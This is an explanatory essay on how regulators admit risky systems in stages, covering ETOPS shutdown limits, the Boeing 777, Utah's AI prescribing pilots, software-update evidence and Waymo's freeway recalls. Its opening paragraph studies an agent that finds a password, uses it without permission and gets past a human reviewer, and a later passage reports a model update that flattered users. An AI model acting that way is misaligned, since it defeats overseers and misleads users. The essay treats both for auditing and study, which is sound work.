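*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops a related idea for AI agents, based on an old technique for estimating rare events. Suppose an agent can cause serious damage only by finding a password, using it without permission, and then getting past a human reviewer. If the agent completes each step in 1 of every 100 cases where it reaches that step, the chance that it completes all three is one in a million. It would take 3 million clean runs to support that figure using the rule of three. Starting 1,000 runs at each step would give a rough estimate with 3,000 runs in total.

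According to the paper, when the risk is very small, the most efficient audit divides its tests about equally among the steps that matter. The saving depends on having identified every route to the damage and on starting the later tests from realistic situations, since an agent that has worked its way to a password may behave differently from one given the password by testers.

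## Rules that tie wider permission to a record

The FAA also counts events that can lead to an accident when it decides how far twin-engine airliners may fly from an airport. An airliner can fly on one engine, so a single engine shutdown rarely hurts anyone, and shutdowns happen often enough to measure. The agency states in advance how low the shutdown rate must be before it will allow a longer distance. Utah is trying something similar with software that prescribes medicine, counting patients instead of engine-hours.

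### From 60 minutes to five and a half hours

US rules used to keep twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at the speed they can fly on one engine in still air. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) traces how the agency raised this limit to 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes more widely in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. The 2007 rule allowed routes beyond 180 minutes, and Boeing (2011) announced approval for its 777 to fly up to 330 minutes from an airport.

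The shutdown limits below come from the FAA's *Appendix K*. The last column is a rough estimate of the chance of losing both engines on an eight-hour flight.

| Furthest from an airport | Most shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing both engines |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 12.5 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 52 million |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 114 million |

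The shutdown rate in the 180-minute row is 0.00002 per engine-hour. Two engines running for eight hours make 16 engine-hours, so the chance that one of them stops is 16 × 0.00002, or 0.032 per cent. If the aircraft is then three hours from an airport, the chance that the other engine also stops on the way is 3 × 0.00002, or 0.006 per cent. Multiplying the two gives about 1 in 52 million. Both chances depend on the shutdown rate but only the second depends on the distance, so halving the rate would allow four times the distance at the same risk.

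Before an aircraft and engine can qualify on their record, the world fleet must normally log 250,000 engine-hours. Flights close to airports count toward that total. An engine failure half an hour from Chicago provides much the same evidence as one over the Pacific, at far less risk. Under the guidance that preceded the 2007 rule, the airline also needed a year's experience with the aircraft before flying 120-minute routes, and a year of flying 120-minute routes before flying 180-minute routes.

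A record of 250,000 hours is limited statistical evidence of a low shutdown rate. Five shutdowns in that time give a measured rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, but the 95 per cent upper confidence bound is about 0.042. Even with no shutdowns, the rule of three gives a bound of 0.012, which is above the strictest limit. The FAA still accepts the measured rate, and it gets additional confidence from an engineering review of why engines stopped and whether the manufacturer's remedies work.

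The calculation also assumes that the engines fail independently, and sometimes they don't. The FAA describes two twin-engine airliners that ran out of fuel and landed without power, one in 1983 because ground staff had loaded too little and the other in 2001 because of a leak the crew didn't know about. Neither risk would have shown up in a record of earlier engine shutdowns. So the rules also require low-fuel alerts, three independent sources of electrical power, and cargo-fire protection that lasts for the longest permitted diversion.

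### When a fleet exceeds its limit

Approval depends on continued performance. Airlines must report a shutdown to the FAA within 96 hours, and manufacturers must tell airlines what to fix to keep the worldwide shutdown rate within the limit. If the rate rises above the limit, the FAA asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it and can then order repairs or withdraw the aircraft's approval.

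The agency is more lenient with a single airline because one shutdown can put a small fleet over the limit. Ten twin-engine aircraft that each fly ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year. One shutdown raises their rate to 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the limit of 0.01, where it stays until the shutdown drops out of the 12-month average. A fleet of 100 such aircraft could have seven shutdowns in a year and stay within the limit.

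Even if the small fleet's true rate were exactly 0.01, the fleet would have about a 52 per cent chance of at least one shutdown in a year. Revoking approval automatically would therefore punish many airlines for bad luck. The FAA says it won't revoke an airline's approval solely because of a high rate. The airline has to investigate, and the agency may shorten the permitted distance or end the approval if it finds a common cause that the airline hasn't fixed.

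ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Over the same period, shutdown rates fell to 0.01 or lower, below the 0.02 that the FAA had once considered the best the industry could achieve. Engines would probably have improved anyway, but the rules gave manufacturers and airlines a commercial reason to find the cause of each shutdown.

### The Boeing 777's missing record

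Boeing wanted airlines to fly the 777 on 180-minute routes from its first day in service, when it would have no service record. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) set out what Boeing had to do instead:

- design the engines and their systems to avoid shutdowns, whereas earlier rules had required only that the aircraft could survive one;
- show that the faults behind shutdowns and diversions on earlier aircraft wouldn't recur;
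- put an engine through 3,000 simulated flights and an aircraft through 1,000 flights resembling airline service;
- have no more failures in testing, and no worse ones, than the FAA would expect of aircraft that already had 180-minute approval;
- fix every problem that could endanger a long flight, and report any that appeared later.

The number 3,000 came from experience with earlier aircraft, on which 99 per cent of the problems that led to shutdowns had appeared within that many flights.

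Some commenters on the proposal wanted a period of real service first. One would have required 20,000 engine-hours for engines based on existing technology and 50,000 for new designs. Another argued that no completely new aircraft and engine had ever been reliable enough at the start, and that a test programme was too short to demonstrate the required rate statistically.

The FAA conceded that the 777's flight tests were too short to show statistically that the engines met the shutdown limit. The tests lasted roughly 3,000 hours, or 6,000 engine-hours. By the rule of three, it takes 150,000 engine-hours without a shutdown to show a rate below 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours. An engine with ten times the permitted shutdown rate would have had about a 30 per cent chance of completing the tests without a shutdown. The agency therefore set no shutdown rate for the tests and had a board of its own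 specialists judge each failure and its remedy.

The FAA cited the Airbus A320 when discussing whether a new aircraft could be reliable from the start. The A320's engine shutdown rate was 0.14 per 1,000 engine-hours after four months in service and took 16 months to fall to 0.02. The early rate mostly reflected how little the fleet had flown, rather than an engine that matured slowly. A single shutdown in about 7,000 engine-hours produces a rate of 0.14, and A320s had only two shutdowns in their first two years. This is a fair reading, although two shutdowns are weak evidence that the engine was reliable all along.

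The FAA also had to use judgement during the tests. FlightGlobal reported that one test engine seized on the ground, 35 cycles short of a 500-cycle goal, after someone had drained its oil. The agency had to decide whether an apparent human error should affect the approval. It also let the 1,000-flight trial begin with the related engine ground tests only half complete, according to Aviation Week's *FAA APPROVES 777 ETOPS TESTS*. Both decisions required engineering knowledge, but a regulator also needs to be able to refuse when a manufacturer has a delivery date to meet, as Boeing did.

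The Pratt & Whitney version received 180-minute approval on 30 May 1995, a week before its first commercial flight. But Norris reported that European regulators would allow at most 120 minutes at entry into service, and would want 50,000 engine-hours from the General Electric version before allowing 180.

Norris and Kingsley-Jones reported that the Pratt & Whitney engines had no in-flight shutdowns in the first year, and that more than 40 per cent of flights by aircraft with those engines were on ETOPS routes. This was a good start but not yet proof of reliability. If United's 12 aircraft had each flown all year at their average of 10.5 hours a day, they would have logged about 92,000 engine-hours, which gives an upper bound of 0.033 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours.

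The trials had also missed some faults. Passenger-door mechanisms froze in winter, and the crew had to thaw them with a hair dryer. Springs in the cargo-loading system broke. During the trials nobody had opened those doors, moved any cargo or worked in the cabin. These faults did not threaten the engines, but they show that even 1,000 realistic flights can leave out part of normal use.

The longer record is strong. By 2011 the 777 fleet had flown more than 2 million ETOPS flights. In 2003 one flew for 177 minutes on a single engine and landed safely in Hawaii. GE Aerospace gives a shutdown rate of 0.001 for the engine on later versions, a tenth of the strictest limit if the figure is per 1,000 hours as usual. (It covers only shutdowns that the engine itself caused, so it isn't quite comparable.)

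The FAA's decision looks right, and the method is now a permanent part of its rules. Manufacturers may also combine 15,000 engine-hours of service with most of the tests. But Boeing and its suppliers had decades of experience with how jet engines fail, which helped them reproduce those failures on the ground. Two earlier proposals to skip the service record had failed because the engines performed worse than expected.

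### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah can suspend some of its rules for companies that want to test AI products. In January 2026 it announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The software may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled drugs.

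In October 2026 the state went further. A pilot by Nolla Health lets software issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of creams and other topical treatments, as Becker's Hospital Review reported that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. In both pilots, physicians check less as patients accumulate:

| | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
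| A physician approves each prescription first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A physician reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | A sample | A weekly sample |
| Bound on error rate if the first stage is clean | 1.2% | 3% |
| Bound if both stages are clean | 0.24% | 0.6% |

The Doctronic counts come from the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fortune (2026) instead reported 250 renewals for each category of medication, followed by checks on 10 per cent. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs come to one or two per drug, which is almost no evidence about most of them.

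The bounds are valid only if reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, the bounds double, to 6 per cent and 1.2 per cent for Nolla. Even with perfect reviewers, software that makes a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000 has a 61 per cent chance of making none among the first 500.

For most acne treatments this seems acceptable. The usual harm is irritated skin, which the patient notices and can end by stopping the cream. But some topical acne drugs, such as tazarotene, are unsafe in pregnancy. If ten of the first 500 patients were pregnant, ten correct decisions would bound the error rate for that group at only 26 per cent. If the list includes such a drug, a fixed rule that sends pregnant patients to a physician would protect them better than a larger sample.

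The same approach is harder to defend for renewals. Renewing a heart or diabetes drug after a patient's condition has changed can do serious damage that nobody notices for weeks. One of Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year. Even 1,250 cases without an error would be consistent with a rate of 48 bad renewals per 20,000 patients. If the software made one serious error in 1,000 renewals and physicians then checked 10 per cent of them, they would see one such error for every 10,000 renewals on average.

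Patients can also be harmed if they can't get a renewal, since they may stop taking a drug they need. A fair comparison would be with the errors and delays of ordinary clinics. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported about three months into the pilot that there was no robust evidence of benefits yet, because most of those measurements were scheduled for later phases.

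### What the renewal pilot has found

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. For the other 9 per cent, they asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases.

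The 91 per cent figure is the better one to use because only the questioned cases went to a second physician, who could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. But a physician who asks for more information hasn't necessarily found a dangerous error. Doctronic rated the disagreements in its early reports to the state as carrying no more than "minor-to-moderate" risk, and neither the company nor the public reported a serious incident in the first three months.

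When the software declined to renew and passed the case to a physician, physicians called it overly cautious 31 per cent of the time. The company says it can tune the system to approve more renewals. That may help patients, but the record so far comes from the more cautious version, so it provides little evidence about the cases that only a tuned version would approve.

Doctronic's evidence on entering the pilot had a similar gap, because it came from a different task than deciding whether somebody should stay on a drug for another 90 days. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the data that impressed the state came from urgent-care video consultations, where the software's treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99 per cent of cases.

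The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in April it called for the pilot's immediate suspension. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*, the AI office replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. That is a good answer for the first phase, but it doesn't apply to the later ones. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

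Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase. This supports counting patients rather than months, because a rule that relaxed the checks after six months would have done so regardless of how much evidence had been collected.

### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators also plan to admit machine learning in stages, but they sort it by function. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety favours starting with lower-risk uses and separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in operation. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, distinguishes AI that assists a person, AI that works with a person as a team, and AI that acts with little or no supervision. EASA's 2024 guidance covers the first two categories, and in November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on formal specifications.

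Neither plan sets a threshold, like the 0.02 shutdown rate, for moving a function from one level to the next. One would be hard to choose because a shutdown means much the same thing on every airliner, but there is no common unit of failure for a camera system that misplaces a runway and a program that misreads a maintenance log. For now, the agencies will have to judge such systems case by case.

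### Fixed thresholds against judgement

The best argument for a fixed threshold is that people set it before they know who will fail it. Challenger's managers raised the acceptable limit on O-ring erosion as erosion appeared. By contrast, an airline that wants a 180-minute route knows the required rate years ahead and can't negotiate a higher one when it struggles to meet it. A published number also lets outsiders check whether the regulator followed its own rule.

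But someone has to decide which events count as failures. Airlines objected that the FAA's proposed definition of an engine shutdown would include events in which the crew never shut the engine down. The agency agreed to exclude cases in which the engine restarts automatically. It still counts cases in which a pilot briefly cycles the start control, even if the engine then runs normally for the rest of the flight. Utah likewise has to decide whether a physician's request for more information counts as an error. Depending on the answer, Doctronic's error rate could be near zero or as high as 9 per cent.

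A company can also meet a required count without providing the evidence the count is supposed to represent. Five hundred straightforward cases of mild acne in teenagers would meet Nolla's threshold but reveal little about complicated patients. A human reviewer can spot this. The FAA also used judgement to recognise that one shutdown in a small fleet may be bad luck, and that the 777's tests could replace a service record.

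The risk is that reviewers will use their judgement mostly to approve systems, because applicants take part in the review and future passengers or patients do not. It seems best to treat the required number as a minimum and let reviewers hold back a system that has met it. Regulators should be able to make exceptions, but only as the FAA did for the Boeing 777, when it published the substitute conditions and answered objections before Boeing had met those conditions.

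For Utah, that would mean adding a maximum rate of dangerous errors to the patient counts, with separate counts for groups of drugs with similar risks. The state should also decide in advance what finding would restore the requirement for approval before each prescription. It can demand changes at any time, but officials will find it easier to demand them of a popular service if they have already written down when they would do so.

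## Carrying evidence over to a changed system

Patients or engine-hours can be added into a single count only if the system stays the same throughout. If a company retrains its prescribing software after the 300th patient, the first 300 results come from a version that is no longer in use. Most AI systems change like this between expansion steps, but the new version usually shares a lot with the old one, so the old results still provide some evidence about it. The operator can freeze the system, restart the count, rerun a fixed set of tests, or argue that the new version is no worse and include the old results with less weight.

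### Freeze, restart or retest

Freezing a system keeps all the existing evidence about it relevant. Bishop and colleagues say the traditional rule for critical functions is to avoid change, because each change undermines confidence that engineers built through expensive checks. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI that changes, manufacturers generally lock their software once it is authorised.

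But a frozen system keeps its faults. Waymo had to change its software to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses. A frozen system can also get worse, for instance when a hospital buys a scanner whose images look different from the training data. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events misses this kind of gradual decline, which isn't a reportable event.

Restarting the count is the strictest option. Under IEC 61508, an international safety standard, past operation counts as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao suggest in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (2021) that this is too severe, since small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability. Frequent updates would also keep the count low. A fleet that drives 5 million miles a month and gets new software every month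 never has more than 5 million miles on one version. Even if nobody dies in those miles, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 60 deaths per 100 million miles, about 55 times the human rate.

Rerunning a fixed set of tests is quick and lets developers compare two versions case by case. Suppose the old version gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and the new one corrects 40 of those errors but makes 20 new ones. The error rate falls from 10 to 8 per cent. But if the 20 new errors all concern patients with one rare condition, the update is dangerous for those patients. Developers should review every case where the two versions' outputs differ. They will still miss problems that the tests don't cover. Ariane 5's guidance software, which failed on the rocket's first flight, would have passed any rerun of Ariane 4's tests.

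A regression is a failure by the new version on a task that the old version handled. Retraining a neural network makes regressions hard to rule out because it changes parameters that many behaviours depend on. The researchers Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84 to 51 per cent, about as good as guessing, while the older GPT-3.5 got much better at the task over the same period. This is one narrow task and the models are long out of date, so the result shows how large a regression can be but not how common regressions are.

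### Confidence in improvement

An operator who wants to use the old record as evidence for a changed system has to state how likely it is that the change made nothing worse. Salako and colleagues call this confidence in improvement, although the system only has to be no worse than before. Developers might base this confidence on having fixed known faults, used better methods, or added an independent monitor that can stop the machine. The same mathematics covers an unchanged system that moves to new conditions, so it applies to expanding the envelope as well as updating the system.

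One of their examples is a driverless car moving to a second city. The company wants to be 95 per cent confident that the car will cause at most one death per 100 million miles there, roughly the human average. Its engineers had a stricter goal, a rate 100 times lower. The method is conservative Bayesian inference, described earlier, which takes a few stated beliefs and assumes the worst about everything else. Here the company believes three things before counting any miles:

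- it is 90 per cent confident that the car meets the goal in the old city;
- it is 90 per cent confident that the car meets the goal in the new city;
- it is 95 per cent confident that the car is no less safe in the new city than in the old one.

The worst set of probabilities that fits these beliefs has four possibilities. The last column gives the chance, under each, that the car would drive 460 million miles in the old city and 17 million in the new one without a death.

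| Possibility | Probability beforehand | Chance of the clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the goal in both cities | 85% | 95% |
| Almost perfect in the old city, just misses the required rate in the new one | 5% | 84% |
| Just misses the required rate in both | 5% | 0.8% |
| Causes a death on every mile in the old city, meets the goal in the new one | 5% | 0 |

Multiplying across each row gives about 0.810 for the first row and a total of about 0.043 for the two rows in which the car isn't safe enough in the new city. The company's confidence is therefore 0.810 / (0.810 + 0.043), or about 95 per cent.

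In general, let θ be the confidence that the car meets the goal in each city and φ the confidence in improvement. Let ε be the goal, p the required rate, and m and n the clean miles in the old and new cities. When φ is greater than θ and θ is above a half, the guaranteed confidence is

(φ + θ − 1)g / [(φ + θ − 1)g + (1 − φ)u + (φ − θ)v],

where g = (1 − ε)^(m+n), u = (1 − p)ⁿ and v = (1 − p)^(m+n). These are the chances of the clean record in the first three rows. (The formula for u treats "almost perfect" as perfect.)

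Using only its belief about the new city, the company would need 75.5 million clean miles there. The old record changes that as follows:

| Clean miles in the old city | Clean miles needed in the new city |
|---|---|
| 75.5 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 1 billion | 21 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

So a good record can replace more than three-quarters of the new driving, but beyond about 460 million miles, more clean miles make things worse. This happens because the company said it had a 5 per cent doubt about the improvement but didn't say when the doubt applies, so the worst case is a car that is almost perfect in the old city and inadequate in the new one. Each clean mile in the old city makes it more plausible that the car is almost perfect there. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to such a belief, and rightly, because experience wouldn't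 normally support it.

The company also needs a fairly strong argument that the changed system is an improvement before it can use the old record. If it were only 80 per cent confident in the improvement, less than its confidence in the car itself, no number of old miles would reduce the new driving required under this form of the method.

### How doubt limits the old record

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove the paradox by requiring a stronger belief. Whatever the old system's true failure rate is, the new one must be no worse with probability φ. Adding an independent safety monitor could justify this, because the new system should then fail only where the old one would have failed too. As the old record grows without limit, the guaranteed confidence in the new system approaches

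φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Before the new system has operated, n is 0 and this equals φ. With a 5 per cent doubt about the improvement, even a trillion clean miles on the old version guarantee no more than 95 per cent confidence in the new one. At the rates in the driverless-car example, reaching 99 per cent would then take 167 million clean miles on the new version. With a 2 per cent doubt it would take 71 million, and with a 1 per cent doubt it would take no further miles.

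The doubt should reflect how often similar changes have done harm. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 60 comparable updates with no harmful ones to bound that frequency at 5 per cent. At one update a month, that takes five years. A bound of 1 per cent requires 300 updates. These figures hold only if someone checked each update for harm. For retrained networks, the risk of regressions makes it hard to argue for the stronger belief at all.

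The immediate risk to users can be much worse than the old system's record suggests. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers an old system known to fail once in 1,000 uses and a replacement believed with 90 per cent confidence to be no worse. The replacement's chance of failing on first use could be as high as about 1 in 10, with nearly all of that risk coming from the remaining 10 per cent doubt, as with the new airliner described earlier.

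A short test rules out the worst possibilities. If the assessor has a further 1 per cent doubt that the old system is as good as claimed, the bound starts at 11 per cent. It falls to 0.5 per cent after ten clean tests and to just over 0.1 per cent after 1,000. More tests won't take it below 0.1 per cent, because the assessor has claimed nothing better for the old system.

An operator can't simply treat a new version as the old one, even if they are certain that it is no worse. Suppose the old system is equally likely to be perfect or to fail in 2 of every 1,000 uses on average, while the new one is equally likely to be perfect or to fail in 1 of every 1,000. After 1,000 clean tests of each, the expected failure rate is 0.024 per cent for the old system and 0.027 per cent for the new one. The new system is better, but any fault it has is harder to catch, so the same number of clean tests is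 weaker evidence that it has none.

### Changes authorised in advance

Medical regulators have tried to avoid judging each update from scratch. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies to sell a device, and the FDA authorises them together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

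- a description of each planned change, including the performance the changed device must reach;
- a protocol for making and testing the changes, which covers data, retraining, evaluation and the release of updates, with pass marks fixed in advance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

If a retrained version misses its pass mark, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Releasing it anyway would generally make the device illegal to sell. The plan also doesn't permit autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out. For example, a manufacturer might get advance permission to retrain scan-reading software on images from another make of scanner, but not to use it for a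 different disease.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, was updated under such a plan. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall accuracy as the original, on patients whose data the developers hadn't used for training. It also had to be no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. Keeping the original targets prevents small losses from adding up. If developers compared each version only with the last and tolerated a loss of one percentage point each time, ten updates could lose ten points. The subgroup comparison can reveal regressions that an average hides, but if a subgroup has few patients, it can reveal only large ones.

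Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices in 2024 alone, or 16.7 per cent. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but by either count most devices have no plan. Dabek and colleagues suspect that there are barriers nobody has yet identified.

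The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. A substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider defined the change in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. A definition as broad as "we may retrain the model to improve it" would cover almost any change.

A change control plan works well for changes that developers can describe in advance and failures common enough to show up in a test set. It doesn't establish how much of the old operating record is still valid evidence for the changed system. For rare failures, the manufacturer still needs an argument that the new version is no worse.

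### Releasing an update to a few users first

An operator can also give the update to 1 per cent of users and keep everybody else on the old version. This limits the harm from a bad update and makes the update easier to reverse. If the operator picks the users at random, both groups face the same conditions at the same time, so a difference between them probably comes from the update.

Suppose the small group uses the new version 100,000 times, and the update has doubled the failure rate:

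| Old failure rate | Failures expected at the old rate | Failures expected with the update | Can the operator tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 200 | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 20 | Probably |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 2 | No |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 0.2 | No |

In the last row, the small group has an 82 per cent chance of having no failures. A partial rollout is therefore good at catching crashes and common errors, but it can't show that an update has left a very low accident rate unchanged. A week-long trial will also miss harm that takes months to appear.

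The table depends on somebody noticing each failure, but users may not complain about a change they enjoy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The update had done well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it beforehand had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the measurements and released the update.

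Some problems appear only when everyone has the update. If 1 per cent of a city's driverless cars run new software that makes them wait for one another at junctions, they will rarely meet, so the trial will go smoothly. Once the whole fleet has the software, the cars could block the street.

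## Driverless cars on freeways

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has introduced both new software and new kinds of road in phases. It began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Over the next year it restricted them twice, then stopped them throughout the United States. Filings with regulators document much of what went wrong, so outsiders can follow this expansion more closely than most.

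### How Waymo decides that it is ready

Waymo holds a readiness review before it releases safety-relevant software, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle, according to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria the company uses:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have found the hazards and reduced those above a target risk |
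| Cybersecurity | Whether attackers could exploit known weaknesses |
| Verification and validation | Whether each written requirement has passed its test |
| Collision avoidance | How the car copes when other road users cause a conflict |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, against human drivers |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops, slows or strands itself improperly |
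| Rules of the road | How often the car breaks traffic rules |
| Vulnerable road users | How the car behaves near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Rare situations that could cause serious injury |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Whether managers review and resolve known risks on time |
| Field safety | Whether staff watch the fleet and can suspend service |

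For collision avoidance, Waymo compares the car with a model of an unimpaired driver who is already looking at the danger. This is a stricter standard than the performance of the average driver, who is sometimes distracted.

A closed freeway lane, the hazard that later caused the trouble, falls under several of these criteria, since entering one breaks a traffic rule, endangers workers on foot and could cause a severe crash. Waymo does not publish most of its pass marks, so nobody outside the company can tell how demanding the tests were. Favarò and colleagues say that companies and regulators should first agree on what to measure.

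Before Waymo decides on a release, the specialists responsible for each method write a report and propose targets. A steering committee of senior leaders weighs the reports and makes a recommendation, and then a Safety Board approves or rejects the release. A separate team writes the safety case, but everyone involved works for the company.

The board also decides how to release the system. It can exclude a condition such as dense fog from the operational design domain (ODD), phase the rollout, cap the fleet's total mileage and divide that mileage between cities. For example, a city with less predictable rain might get fewer miles, even if the same rainfall limit applies everywhere. These are the right controls for limiting exposure, although Favarò and colleagues don't explain how the board calculates the mileage cap.

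No criterion automatically outranks the others, and the board combines the results by judgement. This is hard to avoid because a hacking risk and a stranded car can't be measured in the same unit. Waymo has sometimes blocked or restricted a deployment because of a single event. But the published method has no rule to stop a long and excellent record on city streets from making up for limited evidence about freeways.

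### From test drivers to paying passengers

California makes companies test with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply to offer a service. Rules approved in April 2026 require 50,000 miles of testing in each phase for cars (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). If a car drove 50,000 miles without entering a closed lane, that would show only, with 95% confidence by the rule of three, that it enters one less than once every 17,000 miles or so.

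Waymo added its own stage, in which employees rode on Phoenix freeways with nobody behind the wheel from early 2024, nearly two years before the public could. Employees know what they are agreeing to and have good reason to report odd behaviour, but they take too few trips to reliably reveal rare problems. If the software entered a closed lane once per million freeway miles on average, employees riding 300,000 miles would have a 74 per cent chance of never seeing it happen. A public service with thousands of cars could run into the problem within weeks.

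On 21 November 2025, the same month as the freeway launch, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) enlarged the area where Waymo could operate, according to a map published by the CPUC, the state's utilities commission. The cars had been confined to the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in the north, and mainly to Los Angeles city limits in the south, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo didn't say when it would use the new territory. A permit allows an operator to expand but doesn't require it to, so the timing wasn't reckless in itself. But an operator that adds freeways and new territory at the same time will find it harder to trace a later failure to either one.

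### Thirteen cars on three dates

According to Waymo's reports to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026. Five more did the same on 19 April. The company's Field Safety Committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures.

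On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In some cases the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, and in others it had prioritised avoiding another freeway hazard. The committee restricted freeway driving again the following day. On 1 June the Safety Board asked for more information, and on 8 June it decided to recall all 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway driving.

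Because every car ran essentially the same software, the thirteen entries on three dates are not independent failures. Likewise, if a hundred cars passed one set of cones correctly, that would count as something closer to one success than to a hundred.

The April repair also didn't cover the May problem. A car that obeys a sign closing a ramp may still drive between cones if its software ranks another hazard higher. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* argues that the service wasn't ready, since construction zones are common on American freeways. The argument is persuasive because engineers should have listed lane closures as a freeway hazard beforehand, even if they could be forgiven for not foreseeing an unusual flood.

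### Back on the freeway after five weeks

Waymo began installing repaired software on 16 June and started returning cars to freeways on 25 June. The update helped cars recognize construction zones better, gave those zones higher priority relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down when it might already be inside one. Waymo also gathered better information about planned closures and let its remote staff help more when a car entered one.

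These changes address both causes of the May entries and limit the damage if the repairs fail. But Waymo's July report contains no test results, such as how many closures the new software had passed in simulation or with a driver aboard, or how many mistakes it made. Waymo may well have had such results, and much of the testing could have taken place before 16 June, but the public record doesn't establish that the cars were ready to return.

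Regulators continued to approve Waymo's wider plans. On 14 August the utilities commission approved Waymo's January filing under the state's rules for paid driverless rides, according to a staff review (CPUC, 2026).

The entries then resumed, and recall documents cited by Rivers list eight between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo released an update on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three cars drove into coned-off lanes on 9 November, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

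The right remedy depends on what happened in the missing months, between 25 June and 1 October. If the cars entered no closed lanes in that period, the June repair may have worked until a later software release or a change in driving conditions undid it. If there were entries that the recall didn't count, the repair may never have worked well.

### California closes the freeways

The California DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways from 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones with workers present. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers both the company's commercial permit and its driverless testing permit. Waymo can still test on freeways with trained specialists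 at the wheel.

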